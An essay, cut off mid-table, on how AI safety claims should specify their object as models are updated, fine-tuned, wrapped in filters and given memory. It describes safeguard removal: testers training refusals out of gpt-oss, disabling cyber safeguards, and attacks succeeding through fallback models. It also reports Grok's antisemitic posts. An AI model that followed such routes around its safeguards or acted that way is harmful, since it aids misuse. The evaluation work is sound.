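# What a Safety Claim Refers to When an AI Model Keeps Changing

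## What changes after release, and what a safety claim says

Developers of large AI models test them before release. They check, for instance, whether a model will help with a crime if asked, and whether it can break into a computer network. They publish the results, and customers, regulators and courts may rely on them months later. By then the product has often changed. The developer may have put a newer model behind the same name, or rewritten the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Customers may have trained their own versions, and many products now store facts about each user and use them in their answers.

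A *safety claim* is a statement that a named thing has a particular safety property under specified conditions and for a specified period. For a product that keeps changing, that thing could be a file of model weights, the whole service built around it, each customer's version, a permitted range of changes, or the company responsible. The choice affects what testers examine, what developers disclose, and who pays for harm.

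### The parts of a deployed product

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. For example, a formula that estimates the price of a flat as 4,000 euros times its floor area in square metres has a single weight, 4,000, and changing it changes every estimate.

A *snapshot* is one fixed, saved version of a model's weights, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, a dated version of Anthropic's model Claude. An *alias* is a product or interface name that the developer can point at different snapshots over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a single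 snapshot.

Most people use a model through a *serving system*, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), filters, routing, tools, memory and hardware settings. In a bank's chat assistant, for example, the prompt limits the model to the bank's own products, a filter blocks abusive messages and a tool looks up balances. Anthropic promises customers that the weights behind a model ID will stay the same. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and it warns that updates to these parts occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

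*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. An *adapter* does a similar job without altering the original weights. It is a small set of added weights that the operator loads alongside them, so one copy of a model can serve the hospital with one adapter and a law firm with another. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with little or no further training, and may produce a model that nobody has tested. An engineer can average two versions of one model, one fine-tuned on Japanese text and the other on mathematics, so that a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3 in the merged model.

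*Memory* is information that a serving system keeps between conversations and supplies to the model later. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets meal plans without meat a month later, though the model's weights haven't changed. An *adapted variant* is a version of the model shaped for or by one user or customer through fine-tuning, an adapter, memory or learning in use.

### Train, freeze, test, deploy

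The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers train the model and then stop changing its weights. Testers at the company or a government institute examine the frozen model and write a report. The developer then releases that same model, and its weights stay fixed while people use it. Improvements come in a new version, which goes through the sequence again. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, most deployed systems based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) also do not learn during use, and engineers retrain them once their performance has dropped.

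The rest of the sequence depends on the freezing step, which is easy to overlook. The testers' report applies to the product only because the product contains the same model they tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in their 2026 position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, state the underlying assumption that a given input produces the same probability distribution of outputs for every user on every day. Where that is true, one test result covers everybody until the next version is released. The version name identifies the same model for testers and customers, so it is clear which model a safety claim refers to.

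Treating a model as a file was always a slight simplification, because most people used the file only inside a product, with a system prompt and other software around it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also concedes that providers reveal little about how often they update their models.

### Changes that somebody decides to make

A developer can put new weights under an old name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its list of updates for programmers, includes the alias `chat-latest`, which points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time. Between 5 May and 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced a snapshot behind that name four times, each time recommending a different model for production use. Developers can also make smaller changes to a model without renaming it. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4 by updating its image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers the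 model can process, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. In February, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. A claim about how GPT-5.4 handles dangerous images would need to be rechecked after the March update, but a claim about what GPT-5.2 refuses probably still holds after the speed-up.

Prompts and filters can change while the weights stay the same, sometimes with drastic effects. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as attributing the posts to a software update late on 7 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports xAI's fuller explanation that an outdated instruction,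 included in the system prompt by mistake, led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and that the underlying model was not at fault. This is the company's own account, and xAI has a commercial interest in clearing the model it sells. If the account is right, a test of the weights alone would have given the same result before and after the update.

Milder cases are probably more common. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes, including this one, none of which changed the model's weights. Each affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule,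 so two customers could be using differently configured systems at the same time. The complaints were about quality rather than safety, but a prompt edit can also change what a model refuses.

Customers also change models after release. OpenAI has long let businesses upload examples to create their own fine-tuned versions of its models, but it is now winding the service down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft has extended support for fine-tuning two older OpenAI models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, puts the number of customers using fine-tuned versions of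 them in the hundreds. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune or merge them without asking the developer.

### Changes that come from use

All of these changes need a decision by a developer or a customer, but other systems change simply because people use them. *Continual learning* is any mechanism by which a deployed system's behaviour keeps changing with its own experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels above a frozen system, which has no such mechanism, according to where in the system the change occurs.

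| Level | What carries the change | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that treats every question as its first |
| In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | A chatbot that keeps to a correction the user made three messages ago |
| Storage-based | A store outside the weights | From one conversation to the next | ChatGPT's memory, or notes that an AI agent writes to a file |
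| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | From one conversation to the next | A coding model whose weights shift as users accept or reject its suggestions |

To write the scheme mathematically, let *z* stand for everything a system carries at a given moment: earlier messages, stored memories, weights, and settings. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the odds of each answer depend only on the input. At the other levels *z* changes with experience, so the odds of a harmful answer to the same question can differ between days or between users. A single product can combine several levels.

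In-context and storage-based learning are both in wide use. ChatGPT's memory shows how storage has advanced in two years. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote during a conversation when there was a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked. A newer version, which OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, also updates memories as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore in July becomes a note about a past trip. The system can therefore change between a user's visits even if its weights stay the same and the user has told it nothing new.

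It is less clear how widely parameter-based learning is used. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as a subject of research, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains models on its users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Accepted suggestions count as rewards and rejected ones as penalties, and it takes one and a half to two hours to release new weights and collect the next round of data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. In that time the company gathers billions of tokens (fragments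 of words) from use, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave provider-released versions and one-off fine-tuning out of their discussion of continual learning because they are interested in changes that are continuous and automatic. Cursor's engineers test each set of weights before release, so it seems most accurate to call Composer a rapid series of snapshots under one name. Cursor still trains, freezes, tests and deploys each version, but so quickly that an outside tester who needs a week would be reporting on weights that may have been replaced dozens of versions ago.

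Researchers also disagree about whether changes to a system's memory count as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference matters a great deal for repair, but the wider usage of Pacchiardi and colleagues, which includes memory, is more helpful for safety claims, because a claim about behaviour fails when the behaviour changes, whatever the cause. They conclude that testers should study a system's *trajectory*, the path its capabilities and tendencies take as it learns in use.

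### The four parts of a claim

Suppose a developer makes a familiar kind of claim, that its AI "complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests". The developer has stated only a property. A complete safety claim also includes the object (exactly which system has the property), and the conditions and period in which the property holds.

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's *capabilities*, what it can do, from its *propensities*, what it tends to do. The 1% figure describes a propensity. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning may get it to do so. At the usual 95% confidence level, a claim of "fewer than 1%" requires about 300 refusals in a row to randomly chosen harmful requests. After only 100, the true rate of compliance could still be close to 3%.

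The conditions include which requests the tester sent, in which languages, with which tools switched on, and how persistently. Persistence alone can change what the number means. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The period is how long the claim is supposed to hold, which may be until a date, until the next update, or for as long as the weights stay the same. A claim made on 15 April 2026 about how Claude Code behaves with its exact system prompt would have described the product for one day.

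The object is the thing the claim is about, and the 1% claim can be true of one object and false of another within the same business. Suppose the developer sends 10,000 harmful requests to the bare snapshot, and it complies with 240. That rate is 2.4%, so the claim is false of the snapshot. In the public app, a filter blocks 180 of those 240 answers before the user sees them. The remaining 60 are 0.6% of the requests, so the claim is true of the serving system. A snapshot that passes on its own may also fail inside a product whose system prompt tells it to be agreeable no matter what.

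Now suppose 1,000 business customers each get a fine-tuned variant, all behind the same filter. The rate is 0.5% in 950 of them and 8% in the other 50, where fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse. The average across variants is just under 0.9%, so the claim is true of the average variant but false of those 50. It may also be false of the variants' combined traffic. If those 50 attract a fifth of all harmful requests, the overall rate is 2%. Anyone who makes a claim about a set of variants has to say whether it covers the average variant, every variant or their combined traffic.

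The sentence needs rewording to apply to a company, because a company does not itself answer requests. It could refer to everything the company serves. If 70% of harmful requests go to the public app, which answers 0.6% of them, and 30% go through customers' direct connections to the unfiltered snapshot, which answers 2.4%, the overall rate is 1.14%. This is above 1%, so the claim is false. The sentence could instead refer to the company's procedures, and claim that the company measures the rate before every release and publishes it. That could be true even if the rate for every product is above 1%.

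### What the claims are for

Evaluations, capability thresholds, system cards and liability rules all depend on safety claims. Because they serve different purposes, their claims need not refer to the same thing.

An evaluation measures only the versions of a model that were tested. To find out whether a model could give real help with a biological weapon, for example, experts put increasingly sophisticated requests to it and record how much dangerous information it returns. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that in practice developers test several versions: the snapshot they plan to release, fine-tuned versions of it, and versions from before the model was trained to refuse.

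A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections. For example, evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen might oblige its developer to guard the weights more closely against theft. A thief would not keep the public app's filter, so a safety claim made for this purpose should cover the weights and whatever a capable person could do with them, and the app's behavior is largely irrelevant.

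A system card is the document in which a developer reports the safety tests of a released model or system. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, slides from a 2026 talk, Chan compares such documents to nutrition labels and points out that their tests cover a static model at release. Readers mostly want to know about the current product, which may have had silent updates, meaning changes that affect users but that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

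A liability rule determines which person or organisation pays for harm, since model weights have no assets of their own. The version that matters is the one the user had on the day of the injury, including any fine-tuning by a customer and anything in memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects liability to be harder to assign when systems learn in use, because the cause may lie in the original training, in what the system learned afterwards or in a combination of the two. For a court, a test of the developer's snapshot in January is only limited evidence of what a hospital's variant did in March.

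## A claim about a fixed set of weights

A set of weights is the narrowest thing a safety claim can be about, and the easiest to identify. Developers store weights in files, and anyone who has a file can run it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. A tester can therefore publish the string in a report, and a regulator who receives a file a year later can compute its string and compare the two to check whether the tester examined the same weights.

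Fixed weights make a test repeatable. A second laboratory can run the same questions on the same weights, and researchers who learn of a new danger in March can test the January model for it. Individual answers will vary, but the rates should agree to within sampling error. If a product name is an alias, it may later refer to different weights, so repeating a test under that name may not test the same model.

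A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot compute its hash, because they don't have the weights file. A hash also shows only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ. If one engineer rounds the weights to save memory and another trains the model to stop refusing, both versions get new hashes, and nobody can tell from the hashes which change was dangerous.

### What leaves with the file

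The practical reason to make a safety claim about weights is that thieves steal them and open developers publish them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, limit it, cut off abusers and update the safeguards. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company loses all of these powers over that copy, which keeps the model's abilities but not the protections outside the weights.

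Security measures reflect this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints (snapshots) and stricter isolation among the restrictions that followed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a similar approach in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. The order covered models that "could be easily modified" to do dangerous things, even if users received them with technical safeguards.

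### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights the company published in August 2025, is an example. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it declined to answer. A version that the researchers had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, scored above their baseline for human experts.

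A negative result obtained without safeguards can also cover every product built on the same weights, because a model that fails at a task without safeguards will very probably fail with them too. This inference holds only if the testers gave the model tools at least as good, and at least as much time, as a real user could provide. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers.

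Developers vary widely in the elicitation measures they report. In a comparison of eight developers covering models from 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing "helpful-only" variants, versions trained not to refuse. Google DeepMind reported using tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering. The institute found no mention of elicitation measures for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have used such measures without reporting them, but readers have no grounds for treating a low score from them as the most the model can do.

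The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a prominent test of this kind in November 2026, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built for attack exercises. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the models had to find and use a route through it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%.

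AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect public use. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore supports a claim about what this model can do to this network under these conditions, not about what a ChatGPT subscriber could get the product to do.

OpenAI's risk rating is also about ability, so the test is relevant to it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch on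 17 November. AISI said that its results support the rating for both models. Zero Energy seems closest to the second condition, although a simulated network is still quite different from many real ones.

Leaving the safeguards on would have made the rating circular, because the same safeguards that the rating is supposed to require could keep a dangerous model from receiving it.

### Versions that others could make

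Switching off a filter doesn't change the model's weights, but removing trained refusals usually takes more training, which produces new weights with a new hash. A test of a helpful-only variant therefore tests a model closely related to the released one. Developers accept the substitution because an attacker with the weights could make a similar variant cheaply.

OpenAI took this reasoning further in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that a rigorous assessment of published weights has to include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Before release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of such an attacker. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions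 of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They kept the resulting weights private.

The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's servers, and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level under "Critical". For biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

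Wallace and colleagues got the refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. The modified model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and trailed it on the other three, and it fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

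OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The logic of such a study is easier to see in symbols. Let *W* be the released weights and *M* the set of all versions that a given attacker could make from them. Let *c*(*w*) be the dangerous ability of a version *w*, and *T* the threshold. The developer wants to claim that

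max *c*(*w*) < *T*, taken over every *w* in *M*.

The researchers measured *c*(*w\**) < *T* for *w\**, the most capable version they could make. But the true maximum may be higher, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and the claim needs an upper bound. Inferring the claim from the experiment therefore requires the judgement that the researchers tried at least as hard as any attacker would.

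That judgement was reasonable for August 2025. The team used OpenAI's own training methods, which were better than most attackers could have had. It also tried several ways of raising the model's scores on cyber tasks, and none added more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues concede that larger training sets, better tools or further pre-training might have drawn out more capability. The judgement also gets weaker with time, because the published weights stay available while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Anyone who bases a claim on the attackers of 2025 should state that basis and name a date after which somebody should repeat the work.

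The study also argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The researchers did not give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably understated what they could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the baseline changes as new open models are released. AISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. Wallace and colleagues warn that open models could pass a threshold through a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last. The claim that the modified model is below High does not depend on a changing baseline, and it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to publish weights.

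### Scores taken over several snapshots

Training produces many snapshots, and a developer may test several before choosing which to release. Snapshots that share a product name can score differently. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, was the first to complete an earlier AISI range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later snapshot with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Part of that gap may be luck. If both snapshots had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Still, anyone quoting "the Mythos Preview result" needs to say which snapshot produced it.

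A system card can avoid choosing one snapshot by giving the highest score that any tested snapshot reached. Suppose a card gives 62% as the maximum over four snapshots on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If the released snapshot was one of the four, it scored 62% or less. If the developer released a fifth snapshot, the figure sets no upper limit on its score, and the developer has to argue separately that the last stage of training added little. Wallace and colleagues needed a similar argument in the gpt-oss study because they worked on a near-final snapshot, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one. They note that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

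A maximum also tends to be too high because it favors lucky runs. If three snapshots each succeed 45% of the time and each gets ten attempts, any one of them has a 26% chance of scoring six or more, but the highest of the three scores has about a 60% chance of being six or more.

For a capability threshold, this error is on the safe side. If even the highest-scoring snapshot stays below the threshold, the developer has a stronger case that the released one does too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A maximum score can support a conclusion of this kind, because the conclusion concerns an upper limit on capability.

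When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it described the model as more honest than Opus 4.6 but modestly weaker in one respect, its tendency to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Customers encounter these propensities in the released snapshot. For good behaviour such as honesty, a reader needs that snapshot's own score or, failing that, the lowest score among the snapshots tested. The highest score would overstate the released snapshot's honesty. If a card states that its evaluations used the final snapshot and also gives maxima over several, it should label each figure as a final-snapshot score or a maximum.

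### Safeguards outside the file, and descendants

The main weakness of a claim about weights is that it leaves out much of what protects the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. In a test that requested help evading screening, an early variant without the outside biological classifiers (filters that detect dangerous biology) rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout. A reader who knew only which checkpoint SecureBio had tested could not tell which of these results applied to the product.

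Refusals can even depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single refusal rate for the weights would be wrong for some users, even if testers measured it perfectly.

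Published weights raise a further problem because a popular model can have thousands of derivatives. People fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it and upload the results for others to change again. Toh and Jain note that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates these versions before people use them. They conclude that an evaluation of the original does not transfer to its derivatives, and that safety reasoning should cover everything downstream of a release.

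That conclusion is right about refusals, which are very easy to remove, but too sweeping about ability. A worst-case study like the one on gpt-oss does provide evidence about untested descendants, provided that their makers used no better methods and no larger budgets than the researchers did. It provides much less evidence about a merge with a model that has abilities gpt-oss lacks, because the researchers tried nothing of the kind. The claim that gpt-oss refuses dangerous requests never applied to its descendants. Before OpenAI published the weights, its own researchers had made a version that almost never refused.

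## A claim about the serving system

A claim about the serving system describes something closer to what people use than a claim about the model alone does. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety has no answer until somebody specifies the setting in which people will use it.

### The missing context

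One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets the reader to open a malicious page or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and a document needs attention. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. If a marketer and a fraudster send the model identically worded requests, any rule based on the wording treats them alike, so a model that refuses 90% of the fraudster's requests will also refuse 90% of the marketer's. Better training can't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two requests.

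Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioengineering and propaganda. Someone growing a pathogen would mostly ask about general laboratory technique, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. None of these people needs a jailbreak, so even a model whose refusals nobody could remove would help them.

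The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks on the model itself. They make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are a problem whoever asks for them. For most other misuse, they want the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and monitoring by the company that hosts the model. An analyst who can read hundreds of queries from one account has much more information than a model judging a single request.

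This does not fully support making the claim about the serving system. A chat company's filter usually has no more access to the page behind the link than the model does. The company may know who the customer is and what they asked last week, but an email scanner can still be better placed to catch the fraud. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that providers collect more context by checking users' identities or institutional affiliations, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

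Anthropic faced the biology problem in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. To keep weapon makers from using the model's skills, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. It acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and planned to let selected researchers use the model without the biology restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted the overblocking, and Anthropic's planned remedy resembles Wybitul's.

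Another part of their example is now less convincing. In 2024 they stressed that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. That judgement is about the model's ability, so it matters for every product built on the same weights.

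### Sometimes a model property

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe agrees with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their headline claim. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, that choosing between them takes skill, and that a blanket statement excluding either is unhelpful.

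The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, and O'Keefe accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model. But Narayanan and Kapoor still treat safety in the model as an exception, whereas O'Keefe would have no default and decide case by case.

They are also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to put a safeguard, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask where a question about safety can be answered. Training a model to refuse to write malware can be worthwhile even if a bank can learn little from the refusal rate about the safety of its own chat assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor's question matters more for safety claims. A claim can refer to the weights alone if its truth doesn't vary by setting, as when a model cannot do a task. It needs to specify a setting if its truth depends on who is asking and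 what they will do with the output.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Aircraft and medical device engineers have long assessed products in the setting where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this *downstream* safety. The engineers start from a hazard in a particular use, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and trace it back to the faults that could cause it. AI developers mostly work on *upstream* safety, testing a model's general abilities and adding controls before anyone has settled on an application.

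The same humanoid robot needs different controls in a care home than in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Some standards let engineers analyse a component before they know what system it will be used in. McDermid and colleagues report that this proved difficult even for an electric car motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and the analysis had to cover every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

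Context also determines what counts as a good score. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while attempts to jailbreak AI models can have success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on what a successful jailbreak lets someone do in the particular product.

The boundary between upstream and downstream differs from the boundary between weights and serving system. McDermid and colleagues class a developer's input filter as upstream, even though it is part of the serving system, because it is a general control rather than one designed for a particular use. A claim about a general chat app is therefore largely upstream, even if it covers every filter. A hospital that uses the same service to summarise patients' notes needs its own analysis of what happens when a summary omits an allergy.

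McDermid and colleagues want to keep both kinds of work. They propose a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Separate parts of the safety case cover the general model and the system around it. Looking at the whole system can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. For instance, if a model and the filter that guards it derive from the same base model, the same flaw may cause both to fail.

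### One model, two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

When Fable's classifiers detect signs of misuse, they stop the main model from responding. In most of Anthropic's applications, a flagged cybersecurity request then goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and a flagged biology request to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that customers who connect their own software must configure this fallback themselves. A person who asks Fable a question may therefore get an answer from a model with different weights.

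Anthropic's experience shows how inferring a product's behaviour from its model's weights can go wrong. In June it assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. In September it measured the difference for the 5.1 versions. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes the system card's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

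Some simple algebra shows how this happens. Let *f* be the share of requests that the classifiers flag. Let *a* be the main model's rate of harmful answers to unflagged requests, and *b* the fallback model's rate on flagged ones. The rate for the served system is

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*.

Without the classifiers, the main model would also answer the flagged requests. Its rate of harmful answers on those requests, *c*, would replace *b* in the formula, so the fallback raises the overall rate whenever *b* is greater than *c*. For example, if the classifiers flag 5% of requests, and *a* is 0.1%, *b* is 3% and *c* is 1%, the served system gives harmful answers to 0.245% of requests, compared with 0.145% for the main model alone.

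These rates measure the share of requests that get an answer, not how much damage the answers could do. An attacker may get much less help from the weaker model, which is why Anthropic uses it. Fable could be safer than Mythos against expert hackers and still answer a larger share of the requests it should refuse.

Anthropic also ran attack tests on Fable 5.1 with the production safeguards on. In one test, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through a fallback model's response. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 responses that came from Fable itself. However, the classifiers send the most suspicious requests to a fallback, which left Fable with an easier set, so these figures don't quite establish paddo's conclusion that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. But testing Fable alone could not have found the successful attacks on the fallback.

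The safeguards also affected ordinary work. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which its cyber safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If those errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so Anthropic's knowledge of where the safeguards intervened is better evidence of their effect than the gap itself.

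Anthropic tests Mythos to judge dangerous ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. A test of Fable would have partly measured its classifiers. Mythos has safeguards too, though looser ones, so it is not the bare model. In June, Anthropic also planned to keep the cyber safeguards for biology researchers but not for security partners. One set of weights can thus support several serving systems.

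### Faults that left the weights alone

Anthropic designed the differences between Fable and Mythos, but operators also change a system's behaviour by accident. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on outdated instructions. In August and September 2025, three unrelated faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that the problems came from "infrastructure bugs alone".

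| Fault | Cause, by the company's account | Duration | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts | An update added outdated instructions to the system prompt | About 16 hours from late on 7 July 2025 | xAI removed the outdated code |
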